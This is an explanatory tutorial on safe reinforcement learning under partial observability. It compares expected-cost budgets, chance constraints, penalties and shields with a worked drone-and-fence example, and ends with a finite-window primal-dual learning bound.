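# Safe reinforcement learning under partial observability, with safety constraints kept separate from reward

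## The decision problem: reward, a safety rule and a hidden state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, tries actions and uses a numerical signal, called the reward, to learn which ones work well. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules that the agent must follow regardless of the reward, such as not hitting anything or staying inside a boundary. These rules are harder to follow under partial observability, when the agent's sensors do not reveal the true state of its surroundings. The same action may be harmless in one state but break a rule in another, and the agent cannot tell which state it is in.

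Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) treated a single controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the operations-research theory of hidden states into artificial intelligence. The constrained POMDP, which was in the literature by 2008, combines the two by placing constraints like Altman's on an agent that must act without seeing the state.

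### States, rewards and policies

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent always knows the current state, even when it is very unsure what its actions will do.

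A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The usual measure of a policy is the expected discounted total of its rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. In an MDP the best policy can be simple. There is always one that looks only at the current state and is optimal from every starting point, and its value V* satisfies

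V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ].

An agent that knows T and R can find V* by planning. Value iteration, for example, starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation for V* until the values stop changing. Reinforcement learning applies when the agent doesn't know T and R and has to learn from experience.

A designer could add a rule such as "stay inside the fence" to this model as a penalty in the reward function R. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reasons against this. It is hard to design a single number that correctly balances the task and safety, and a reward that includes complicated safety requirements can have side effects. The alternative is to keep the rule separate from the reward, often as a second signal,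 called the cost, that measures violations.

### When the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and the emission probabilities O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. In the running example of Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in an office building, and a corridor sometimes looks to it like a corner, or a T-junction like an L-junction.

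The simplest policy for such a robot maps the latest observation straight to an action. The robot then does the same thing in every place that looks the same, and it easily gets caught in a loop. Choosing actions somewhat randomly helps it escape, but Kaelbling and colleagues argue that to act really well it has to remember what it has done and observed. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) defines policies as functions of the whole sequence of observations and actions, because the best action may depend on any part of it. That sequence grows without end. With three actions and two possible observations per step, there are already some 60 million possible sequences after ten steps.

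Over an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can find the optimal policy for every POMDP, even given the full model. Without the model, a learner may need exponentially many samples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tests REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm, on six small grid worlds with and without hidden states. REINFORCE did not always converge when the state was hidden, but it quickly learned the optimal policy in all six worlds when the state was revealed.

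An agent in a POMDP can need memory even when there is no reward to maximize. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) studies agents that must reach a goal with probability one and never enter a forbidden state. A memoryless policy is enough for this in an MDP, but in a POMDP the agent can need memory exponential in the number of states.

### The belief and how to update it

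Fortunately the agent does not have to store the history itself. It can keep a belief b, the probability distribution over states given everything observed and done so far, and revise it at every step. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum on the right applies the transition function to the old belief, which gives the predicted probability of each state before the new observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives more weight to states that are more likely to produce that observation. Dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new belief sum to one.

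A correctly computed belief contains all the information that past actions and observations provide about the current state. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. An optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the original problem, but the MDP has infinitely many states.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent should not, in general, keep track of only the most probable state, because an agent that is lost may need to do something quite different from one that is sure of its position, such as stop and look for a landmark. Every action in a POMDP can both change the state and tell the agent something about it, and there is no separate class of actions for gathering information.

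### A drone near its fence

As a running example, a drone flies along a strip of cells. It is allowed in cells 1 to 4, and cell 5 is outside the fence. Its actions are forward (one cell towards the fence), stay and back, and its moves never fail. The reward favours going forward. Given its flight so far, the drone's belief assigns probability 0.9 to cell 3 and 0.1 to cell 4. When it stays, its sensor correctly identifies which of these two cells it is in with probability 0.8.

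Suppose the drone stays and the sensor reads "3". The predicted probabilities are still 0.9 for cell 3 and 0.1 for cell 4. Cell 3 gets the weight 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and cell 4 the weight 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The weights add up to 0.74, the probability of this reading, and dividing by that total gives cell 4 a probability of 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.027. If the sensor reads "4" instead, the weights are 0.18 and 0.08, and cell 4 has a probability of 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.308. Cell 3 is still more likely, because one reading from a sensor that is wrong a fifth of the time does not outweigh starting odds of nine to one.

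The probability of being in cell 4 is also the probability that moving forward breaks the rule. The same arithmetic gives the values for two readings in a row.

| Readings while the drone stays | Probability of cell 4 | Belief support |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.100 | {3, 4} |
| "3" | 0.027 | {3, 4} |
| "4" | 0.308 | {3, 4} |
| "3", then "3" | 0.007 | {3, 4} |
| "3", then "4" | 0.100 | {3, 4} |
| "4", then "4" | 0.640 | {3, 4} |

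The last two rows end in the same reading, so a policy that looked only at the latest reading would have to treat them alike, although forward is more than six times as dangerous in the last row. Two readings of "3" cut the risk of forward from 10% to under 1%, but the agent makes no progress during those two steps.

All these numbers depend on the 0.8. If the drone's software were set up for a sensor that is right 95% of the time, a single reading of "3" would lower its estimate for cell 4 to 0.006, when the correct figure is 0.027.

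The right-hand column of the table needs no such number. The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero, and Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, write its update as a rule about sets. From the support B, after action a and observation o, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }.

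The updated support contains every state that the action could have led to and that could have produced the observation. For the drone, staying leads from {3, 4} to {3, 4}, and either cell can produce either reading, so both remain. The result would be the same whether the sensor was right 99% of the time or 55%, because a reading removes a cell from the support only if that cell could never produce it. To compute the support, the agent needs to know every possible transition and observation, but not their probabilities.

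If a rule demands certainty, only the support of the belief matters. Junges and colleagues show that if some policy is certain to satisfy the specification from one belief, then some policy is certain to do so from every other belief with the same support. So neither the drone with a 0.7% chance of being in cell 4 nor the drone with a 64% chance may go forward. A rule that tolerated a 5% risk would let the first drone go forward but not the second. Working with supports also helps computationally because there are only finitely many of them, while there are infinitely many beliefs, although 20 states already have more than a million possible supports.

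### Three places where a rule can act

Tracking the belief does not by itself enforce the safety rule. In their 2022 experiments, Carr and colleagues gave some agents the exact belief support as an extra input but no other protection, and those agents still made unsafe choices. The system must also enforce the rule, which it can do in the learning objective, in the planner's search, or with a filter on the executed action.

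When the safety rule is part of the learning objective, it changes what the training algorithm optimises. The method of Hogewind and colleagues, for instance, learns to predict reward and cost from camera images. It trains the policy to increase reward, while an adjustable weight on cost pushes the expected cost below a limit. A drone trained this way would make many flights, some ending in cell 5, and would gradually go forward less often when cell 4 is likely. This approach needs no model of the world, only a cost signal during training. However, the rule holds on average at best. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that a budget on expected cost generally permits failures on individual runs.

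A planner with a model, or at least a simulator, can apply the rule while it compares possible futures. With a risk limit of 5%, a planner for the drone would reject going forward immediately, which fails with probability 0.1. It could accept the plan "stay once, then go forward only if the reading is 3". That plan ends outside the fence only if the drone is in cell 4 and the sensor is wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Zaccaria and colleagues point out that most of the theory for constrained POMDPs is about this kind of planning and assumes an explicit model, which an agent that learns purely by interaction does not have.

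A filter lets the policy propose any action and replaces unsafe ones before the agent executes them. Shields, which later sections cover in detail, are filters of this kind. *FAITH* (2026), a method for high-dimensional systems, separates safety from reward completely. One module learns the filter, and another learns the task from a reward with no safety term. The task policy trains with the filter in place so that it can adapt to having its actions replaced.

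Oh and colleagues prove that leaving safety to a separate filter need not reduce reward. Their ideal filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. A policy that is optimal behind this filter earns as much as the best safe policy. However, the theorem assumes that the filter has access to the true state, so it does not apply as it stands when the state is hidden. With the true state, the filter would let the drone go forward from cell 3 and stop it in cell 4. A filter that has only the belief must treat both cells the same way, and if it blocks forward, the move it blocks is safe nine times out of ten.

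Carr and colleagues (2022) divide the field differently, into methods that change the reward function, methods that add a second cost function, and methods that block actions at run time. The first group does not keep the safety rule separate from the reward. Their list omits planning because it covers only learning methods.

### During training and after it

A learning agent goes through a long series of policies, and a safety rule may apply to all of them or only to the last. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters on a real drone, which flies under every policy in the series. Carr and colleagues use the stricter version in their problem statement, requiring every policy the agent uses during training to satisfy the rule and the final one to also maximise reward.

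Their violation counts, averaged over the six grid worlds, show that an agent trained to maximize reward can still break the safety rule often. Over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each, REINFORCE without a shield broke the rule 3,153 times during learning and 1,023 times after it. With a shield, both counts were zero. When the researchers switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the counts rose to 1,867 and 502, so the policy had not learned to follow the rule while the shield was enforcing it. Phasing the shield out gradually reduced the counts to 27 and 5, but still did not guarantee safety.

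Oh and colleagues made a similar comparison with a simulated car on two driving tasks, with no hidden state. A filter that simulated a fallback manoeuvre before each action had no violations during training, in five repetitions of each task. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations because the estimate had errors. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard method that puts the rule in the learning objective, had the most violations on one task and the second most on the other. This is roughly as expected, since an agent that learns the rule from its cost signal has to incur some cost first.

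The filter with the perfect record relied on the car being safe once it has stopped. The drone has a similar fallback. Stay is safe in both cell 3 and cell 4, so a filter can substitute it without knowing which of the two cells the drone is in. If a gust of wind could carry a hovering drone from cell 4 into cell 5, Stay would no longer be a safe fallback.

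## Ways to state a safety rule apart from the reward

Before the drone has taken any reading, going forward has a 10% chance of taking it outside the fenced area. Going forward earns a reward of 1 even if the drone ends up outside, and staying earns nothing. Whether the drone may go forward depends on how the designer wrote the safety rule. A rule that it must never leave the area forbids going forward, while a rule that it may leave with probability at most 0.15 allows it. If leaving has a cost of 1 and the expected cost must be at most 0.05, the best policy is to go forward with probability 0.5.

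### Limits on expected cost

The constrained POMDP uses a limit on expected cost. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write the problem as

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ĉ.

Both expectations start from the initial belief b₀, C is a nonnegative cost, and ĉ is the budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Each expectation averages over everything uncertain at the start, including the hidden state, future observations and any random choices the agent makes.

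The drone does better by randomising than by following any deterministic policy. If it goes forward with probability p, its expected reward is p and its expected cost is 0.1p, so a budget of 0.05 allows p = 0.5. Always going forward exceeds the budget, and always staying earns nothing. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that this happens even when the agent sees the state, and that the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best randomised one. The post also notes that randomisation is hard to justify, because if an autonomous car chooses at random, people will ask who is accountable for the outcome and how to explain it. But if only deterministic policies are allowed, even checking whether any of them meets the constraints is NP-hard.

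Discounting the cost can let a policy meet its budget even though it is certain to break the safety rule. At γ = 0.9, a violation at step 22 counts for 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, so a drone that is certain to leave the fence at that step meets a discounted budget of 0.1. In their problem statement, Hogewind and colleagues discount the reward but not the cost, although they train a network to predict discounted cost. The examples below use undiscounted costs.

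A limit on expected cost also doesn't restrict how the cost is spread over flights. Suppose the cost counts seconds outside the fence and the budget is an average of one second per flight. A drone that spends one second outside on every flight meets this budget, and so does a drone that stays inside on 99 flights and spends 100 seconds outside on the next.

### Why a fixed penalty behaves differently

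A designer could instead subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the drone leaves the fence. Going forward with probability p then earns p(1 − 0.1λ) on average. If λ is below 10, the drone should always go forward, and if λ is above 10, it never should. At exactly 10, every value of p earns zero, so going forward half the time ties with every other policy, and no penalty makes it the only best one.

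The constrained problem has an optimal Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost relative to reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why we can't solve the problem by computing this multiplier once, building it into the reward and solving the resulting ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a solver may return one even when every deterministic policy is a bad answer to the constrained problem. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Learning algorithms therefore keep adjusting the multiplier, as the next section describes.

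A penalty also makes the acceptable risk depend on the size of the reward, which a limit on the risk would not do. With λ = 20, the drone stays where it is when forward earns 1. If the operator raises the reward to 5, forward is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and the drone moves forward, even though its chance of leaving the fence is still 10%.

### Limits on probability

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. If F is the set of forbidden states, a limit on each step is

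Pr(sₜ ∈ F) ≤ δ for every step t,

and a limit on a whole mission of N steps is

Pr(sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ N) ≤ δ.

A per-step risk limit is much weaker than the same limit on the whole mission. If every step is safe with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, a mission of 100 steps is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To keep the mission risk at 5%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.05%.

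If the steps are not independent, a 1% risk at each of 100 steps can give a mission risk anywhere from 1% to 100%. If all the risk comes from one fixed fact, such as a fence in the wrong place on the map, the steps can all fail together and the mission risk can be as low as 1%. If a fault occurs exactly once, at a random step, each step has a 1% risk but the mission always fails. The sum of the per-step risks is always an upper bound on the mission risk. A designer who wants a mission risk of at most 5% can therefore allow 0.05% per step without knowing how the steps depend on each other, although this may be far stricter than necessary.

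A third version limits the probability of a high total cost. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write it as

Pr(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

A chance limit can distinguish between the two drones that each average one second outside the fence. The first satisfies a rule that allows more than ten seconds outside on at most one flight in a thousand, but the second does not. When a violation can happen only once and costs 1, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation, so a chance limit of 0.05 would also make the drone randomize its choice.

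A safety limit on a whole mission can lead a policy to give up on some runs. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* with a simulated delivery robot that must reach its target safely with probability 0.6 and otherwise use as little energy as possible. The standard policy sometimes abandons the delivery, because a failed run uses little energy, and takes a long, safe route the rest of the time. The paper's alternative counts only the energy of successful runs. Average energy use on those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulations, but failed runs can now use a lot of energy. The researchers argue that the standard trade-off is reasonable for reversible violations, such as an office that gets a little too warm, but meaningless for a crash. The drone example has the same flaw, since the drone earns its reward even when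 it leaves the fence.

Computing with chance constraints is harder than computing with expected costs. When the agent sees the state and knows the transition probabilities, an expected-cost problem can be solved as a linear program. A chance constraint depends on the distribution of cost over whole trajectories, and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally not convex. Lu and Yi deal with this by adding the remaining safety budget b to the state. For a given policy, the probability q of eventually exceeding the budget then satisfies

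q(s, b, h) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − w, h + 1),

where h is the time step, a is the action the policy picks and w is the cost of that action. At the final step, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. The algorithm rounds the starting budget down and every cost up, so rounding errors can only make it more cautious. It estimates the transition probabilities from samples and uses the worst case that is consistent with them. The same samples can then certify any policy, with no need for a fresh test of each one.

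The number of samples this takes grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ρ is a margin of safety for the policy that serves as the comparison. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi also prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better. However, they assume that each action has only a few possible next states and that a planner can solve the resulting constrained problem, without claiming that it can do so quickly.

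Both these 2026 methods also assume that the agent observes the true state. In a POMDP, the belief would have to replace the state, and there are infinitely many beliefs, so Lu and Yi's sample bound does not apply.

### Risk before and after a reading

Hidden states also raise the question of when to measure the risk. Suppose the drone stays for one reading and then makes a single decision. As before, the reading is "3" with probability 0.74, which lowers the risk of moving forward to 0.027, or "4" with probability 0.26, which raises it to 0.308. The best policy depends on the form of the rule.

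| Rule | After "3" | After "4" | Overall risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave the fence | stay | stay | 0 | 0 |
| Risk at most 0.1, measured before the reading | forward | forward | 0.10 | 1 |
| Expected cost at most 0.05, measured before the reading | forward | forward 3 times in 8 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Risk at most 0.1, measured after every reading | forward | stay | 0.02 | 0.74 |
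| Penalty of 10 for leaving | forward | stay | 0.02 | 0.74 |

A limit of 0.1 before the reading allows the drone to go forward every time, because 0.74 × 0.027 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.1. The low risk after "3" offsets a 31% risk after "4". Similarly, in the third row, going forward after "3" uses 0.02 of the limit, and the best policy uses the other 0.03 to go forward after "4".

Ho and colleagues use the term "stochastic self-destruction" for a policy that stays within its cost budget on average but knowingly exceeds it after some observations. In their example, a rover chooses between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, and its budget for expected cost is 5. If the sensor detects rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. The optimal policy still takes tunnel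 A, although tunnel B would keep the rover within budget, because the expected cost averaged over both possible readings is exactly 5. If the rover planned again after detecting rocks, with its budget still unspent, it would choose tunnel B, contradicting its original plan.

Such contradictions can occur even when states are fully observed. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses a 1996 example by Haviv, in which a policy that is optimal under a constraint at the start is no longer optimal at a state it later reaches. It resolves this by adjusting the constraint at later states to account for the slack the agent has already used.

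Ho and colleagues go further and change the problem. They require

W(hₜ) + γᵗ V_C(bₜ) ≤ ĉ

after every history hₜ that the policy can produce. W is the expected cost of the actions so far, and V_C is the expected cost still to come, given the current belief. The rover must now avoid tunnel A after detecting rocks. The rule also removes the need for coin flips. With a budget of 0.05, a drone that flips a coin and gets "forward" has already incurred an expected cost of 0.1, so the rule excludes that policy from the start. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets their constraints at every step, some deterministic policy is optimal.

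A chance constraint can take the same form:

Pr(violation from now on | bₜ) ≤ δ for every belief bₜ that the policy can reach.

This still accepts the risk from not knowing the state, such as the 2.7% after the reading "3". It is stricter than a limit at the start. Sometimes no policy can meet it, because an unlucky reading may show that every available action is dangerous.

The last row of the table shows an advantage of penalties. With a penalty of 10 and a reward of 1, the drone goes forward only when the risk is below 1/10, whatever readings came before. It has no leftover risk budget to use after a bad reading.

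### Certain avoidance and reach-avoid

The strictest rule sets the acceptable risk to zero. Carr and colleagues define certain avoidance as Pr(AVOID) = 0, where Pr(AVOID) is the probability of ever entering a forbidden state. A reach-avoid specification adds a goal:

Pr(AVOID) = 0 and Pr(REACH) = 1.

The drone can satisfy certain avoidance by hovering forever. If it must also reach cell 4, it cannot simply go forward from the belief support {3, 4}, and no number of readings will shrink that support. But suppose a docking station in cell 1 stops the drone from going back any further. Three moves back then take it to cell 1 from either starting cell, and three moves forward take it to cell 4. The detour takes six moves but satisfies the specification with certainty.

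Pr(REACH) = 1 guarantees reaching the goal but, as Carr and colleagues point out, sets no upper bound on the number of steps. A later section explains how to compute the winning region, the set of belief supports from which a policy like the drone's detour exists.

### Rules that depend on order

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "do not enter cell 4 before receiving clearance". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. It combines ordinary logic with operators for time, such as X ("at the next step"), U ("until"), F ("eventually") and G ("always"). "Never be outside the fence" is G ¬outside, and the clearance rule is

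¬(¬clear U (cell4 ∧ ¬clear)).

In words, the drone must not go without clearance until a moment when it is in cell 4 and still has none.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) uses safety formulas, which are LTL formulas whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. The clearance rule is a safety formula, but "eventually return home" is not, because a drone that hasn't returned yet may still do so. Every safety formula has a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of modes, that detects violations. The clearance rule needs three modes: waiting, cleared and broken. If the agent treats each pair of cell and mode as one state, the rule about order becomes a rule to avoid every state whose mode is "broken".

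Their specifications have the form P≥1−p(φ), which requires the agent to satisfy the formula φ with probability at least 1 − p. To enforce this, a shield starts with a violation budget of p and divides it among the possible next states. It allows a choice of action only if the expected budget at the next step is no larger than the current one, even under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. This controls the risk of the whole run directly, so the designer doesn't need to guess a safe limit for each step. But the budget is an average over next states, so an agent that has had bad luck may be allowed a high risk from then on, like the drone after a reading of "4".

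The method assumes that the agent sees the labels that move the automaton from one mode to another. A drone that cannot determine whether it is in cell 4 may also be unable to determine whether it has broken the clearance rule. Its belief then has to cover cell-mode pairs, which makes the problem larger.

### Can a single reward do the same job?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising reward is also enough to produce intelligence. They argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk. If they are right, a separate safety rule may be convenient but is not necessary.

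Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that adding up weighted objectives rules out some solutions. Suppose a drone has three routes: a fast one with reward 10 and risk 0.1, a medium one with reward 4 and risk 0.05, and a slow one with neither reward nor risk. If the penalty per unit of risk is below 120, the fast route beats the medium one, and if it is above 80, the slow route beats the medium one. So no penalty selects the medium route, although it is the best single route under a risk limit of 0.06. This objection is weaker if the drone may randomise. Choosing between the fast and slow routes by coin flip has the same expected risk as the medium route, with an expected reward of 5 instead of 4.

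Vamplew and colleagues' second example is lexicographic ordering, which puts safety first and uses reward only to break ties. No single number can represent this ordering. Silver and colleagues treat multiple objectives as a special case of the single-reward problem, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that the single-reward problem is the special case, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

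In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly when the reward hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires the preferences to cover every pair of options, and another requires them to contain no cycles. A third, temporal indifference, governs how an earlier step affects the value of what follows. Safety rules mainly conflict with the remaining two, independence and continuity.

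Under independence, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. The drone with a budget of 0.05 violates this. It prefers staying to going forward, because going forward breaks the budget. If C is also staying, independence requires it to prefer staying to a coin flip between going forward and staying. But it prefers the coin flip, which earns 0.5 and just meets the budget. Under continuity, if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a safe flight with a reward, B a safe flight without one, and C a flight that leaves the fence. A rule that puts avoiding C with certainty ahead of reward violates continuity, because the gamble is worse than B if it has any chance of C and better than B if it has none, so it is never exactly as good as B.

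A defender of the single reward can argue that preferences like these are hard to justify. Every real flight carries some risk, so an operator who refused to accept any risk, whatever the benefit, would never take off. A chance limit of 0.1 is also strange, because it allows a risk of 0.0999 without penalty but rules out a risk of 0.1001 at any reward. The defender can also point out that reward maximisation can still solve constrained problems if the reward may change during training. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states that no fixed reward can express a constrained problem in general, but recasts the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other sets the cost, which acts as a negative reward.

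The best argument on the other side is that a suitable reward may exist and still be hard to design, as both Hogewind and colleagues and Vamplew and colleagues point out. The right penalty depends on facts the designer may not have. In the drone example, the behaviour changes at a penalty of 10 when there is no reading. With one reading, it changes at 3.25 and again at 37, and a different sensor would change both thresholds. A designer can take a limit of "at most 5%" from a regulation without knowing any of this.

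A limit on expected cost still lets the agent trade safety for reward. Violations within the budget carry no penalty, so the agent will use the whole budget for any gain, however small. In the third row of the table, the drone accepts a 31% risk three times in eight for a reward of 1. An agent could behave the same way if the penalty for leaving the fence were 3.25, which is lower than most designers would choose on purpose. When the designer sets a penalty, the environment determines how much risk the agent takes, whereas a budget fixes the risk and lets the environment determine the equivalent penalty.

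## Learning a policy under a cost budget

The standard way to learn a policy under a limit on expected cost is primal-dual learning, which alternates between two updates. The first keeps the Lagrange multiplier λ fixed and improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r − λc in place of the reward r. The second measures the average cost of the new policy and changes the multiplier to

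λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − budget)),

where η is a step size. If the cost is over budget, λ rises and the next policy update puts more weight on avoiding cost. If the cost is under budget, λ falls. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier.

### The drone's multiplier never settles

Before the drone has taken any reading, the risk is 0.1 and the budget is 0.05. As with the fixed penalty, the best policy is always to go forward when λ is below 10 and never to go forward when λ is above 10. In this example, λ starts at 0, the step size is 6, and each policy update finds the best policy for the current λ.

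| Iteration | λ | Best policy | Expected cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always forward | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 34 | 9.9 | always forward | 0.1 | 10.2 |
| 35 | 10.2 | never forward | 0 | 9.9 |
| 36 | 9.9 | always forward | 0.1 | 10.2 |

From iteration 34 on, λ alternates between 9.9 and 10.2, and the policy alternates between always going forward and never going forward. A smaller step size would bring the two values of λ closer together, but the policy would still alternate between these extremes.

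Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, so it cycles instead of jumping. While λ is below 10, the probability p of going forward rises. Once p is above 0.5, the cost is over budget and λ rises too. When λ passes 10, p starts to fall, but λ keeps rising until p is back down to 0.5. Then λ falls as well, and p keeps falling until λ drops below 10. With very small steps, p and λ follow a closed loop around the point p = 0.5, λ = 10.

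The average cost over iterations approaches the budget. Each change in λ is 6 times that iteration's excess cost, so the total excess is always λ/6. After 1,000 iterations, the total excess is 10.2/6 = 1.7, or 0.0017 per iteration, which makes the average cost 0.0517. But to get this average cost in flight, the operator has to keep all 1,000 policies and pick one at random before each flight. If the operator keeps only the last policy, the drone always goes forward if training stopped at an even-numbered iteration and never moves if it stopped at an odd-numbered one.

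### Standing in for the hidden state

The policy also needs an input. The belief would be ideal, but a learner has no model from which to compute it.

A recurrent neural network can summarise the agent's history as a list of numbers, which it updates with each new observation and action. Training on reward and cost determines what information the list keeps, so it may not keep a warning that rarely matters. A learned latent state is a similar summary, but a separate model learns it by predicting the agent's next observation. The simplest option is a fixed window of recent observations and actions, which discards everything older but is the easiest to analyse mathematically.

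Zaccaria and colleagues use such a window to bound both lost reward and excess cost after a finite number of iterations of learning in a constrained POMDP. They believe this is the first guarantee of its kind. Their window of length l holds the latest l + 1 observations and the l actions between them. They treat each possible window as a state of an ordinary constrained MDP. To assign a cost to a window, they compute a belief as if the episode had begun at the start of the window, then average the true cost over that belief.

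This belief can be badly wrong. If the drone has read "4" twice but its window holds only the second reading, the windowed belief gives cell 4 a probability of 0.308, while the full history gives 0.640. So a policy that meets the budget in the windowed model may exceed it in reality.

### How much a window can lose

To bound this error, Zaccaria and colleagues assume uniform filter stability, which means that old information fades at a steady rate. Appending the same action and observation to any two histories must shrink the distance between their beliefs to at most 1 − κ times its previous value, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. After l steps, the windowed belief is within (1 − κ)^l of the true one.

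A belief error of that size changes the expected cost of one step by at most 2(1 − κ)^l, since costs lie between 0 and 1. It also shifts the probabilities of the next observation by at most 2(1 − κ)^l in total. No discounted total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so this shift adds at most 2γ(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ), and the two effects sum to 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, discounted by γ each time, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The windowed model therefore misjudges the total cost of a policy by at most

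δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)².

The same bound holds for the reward. At γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, δ(l) is 200 × 0.5^l, which falls below 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible total, only when l is at least 11. With 5 observations and 4 actions, there are 5¹² × 4¹¹, or about 10¹⁵, full-length windows, and the algorithm updates all of them at every iteration. Both the required l and the number of windows depend heavily on κ.

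| κ | Window length for an error below 0.1 | Full-length windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 800,000 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 | 73 | 5 × 10⁹⁵ |

Some simple problems, including the drone's, have no valid κ. Suppose the probability of cell 4 is 0.1 after one history and 0.5 after another, a distance of 0.4. If the drone stays and reads "4", the probabilities become 0.308 and 0.8, and the distance grows to 0.492. If it then reads "3", they return to 0.1 and 0.5. Alternating readings could keep the two beliefs apart forever, so even a weaker version of the assumption, applied over several steps at once, would fail.

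The assumption tends to hold when the state changes randomly enough, relative to how much the observations reveal, that its past stops mattering. Gusts that moved the drone between cells would help. The worst case is a safety-relevant fact that never changes. If the drone received clearance 20 steps ago and nothing has confirmed it since, a window of length 11 does not include the clearance.

### The tightened limit and the theorem

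Since the windowed model can underestimate cost by up to δ(l), the designer can compensate by giving it a smaller budget. If the real budget is ĉ and the windowed budget is ĉ_l = ĉ − δ(l), every policy that meets the windowed budget also meets the real one. Some policy must have a real cost at least ξ below the real budget, with ξ larger than 2δ(l), or there may be no policy whose windowed cost is strictly below the smaller budget.

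The algorithm then runs primal-dual learning on the windows. In each window, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η₁Q), where Q is the estimated long-run value of that action under r − λc, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It updates λ as for the drone, but also caps it. Leaving out constants and factors of 1 − γ, the theorem bounds the averages over K iterations by

reward shortfall: δ(l) + (e + [ĉ − ĉ_l + δ(l)]₊) / ξ_l + √(log|A|) / (ξ_l √K),

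excess cost: [ĉ_l − ĉ + δ(l)]₊ + e + √(log|A| / K).

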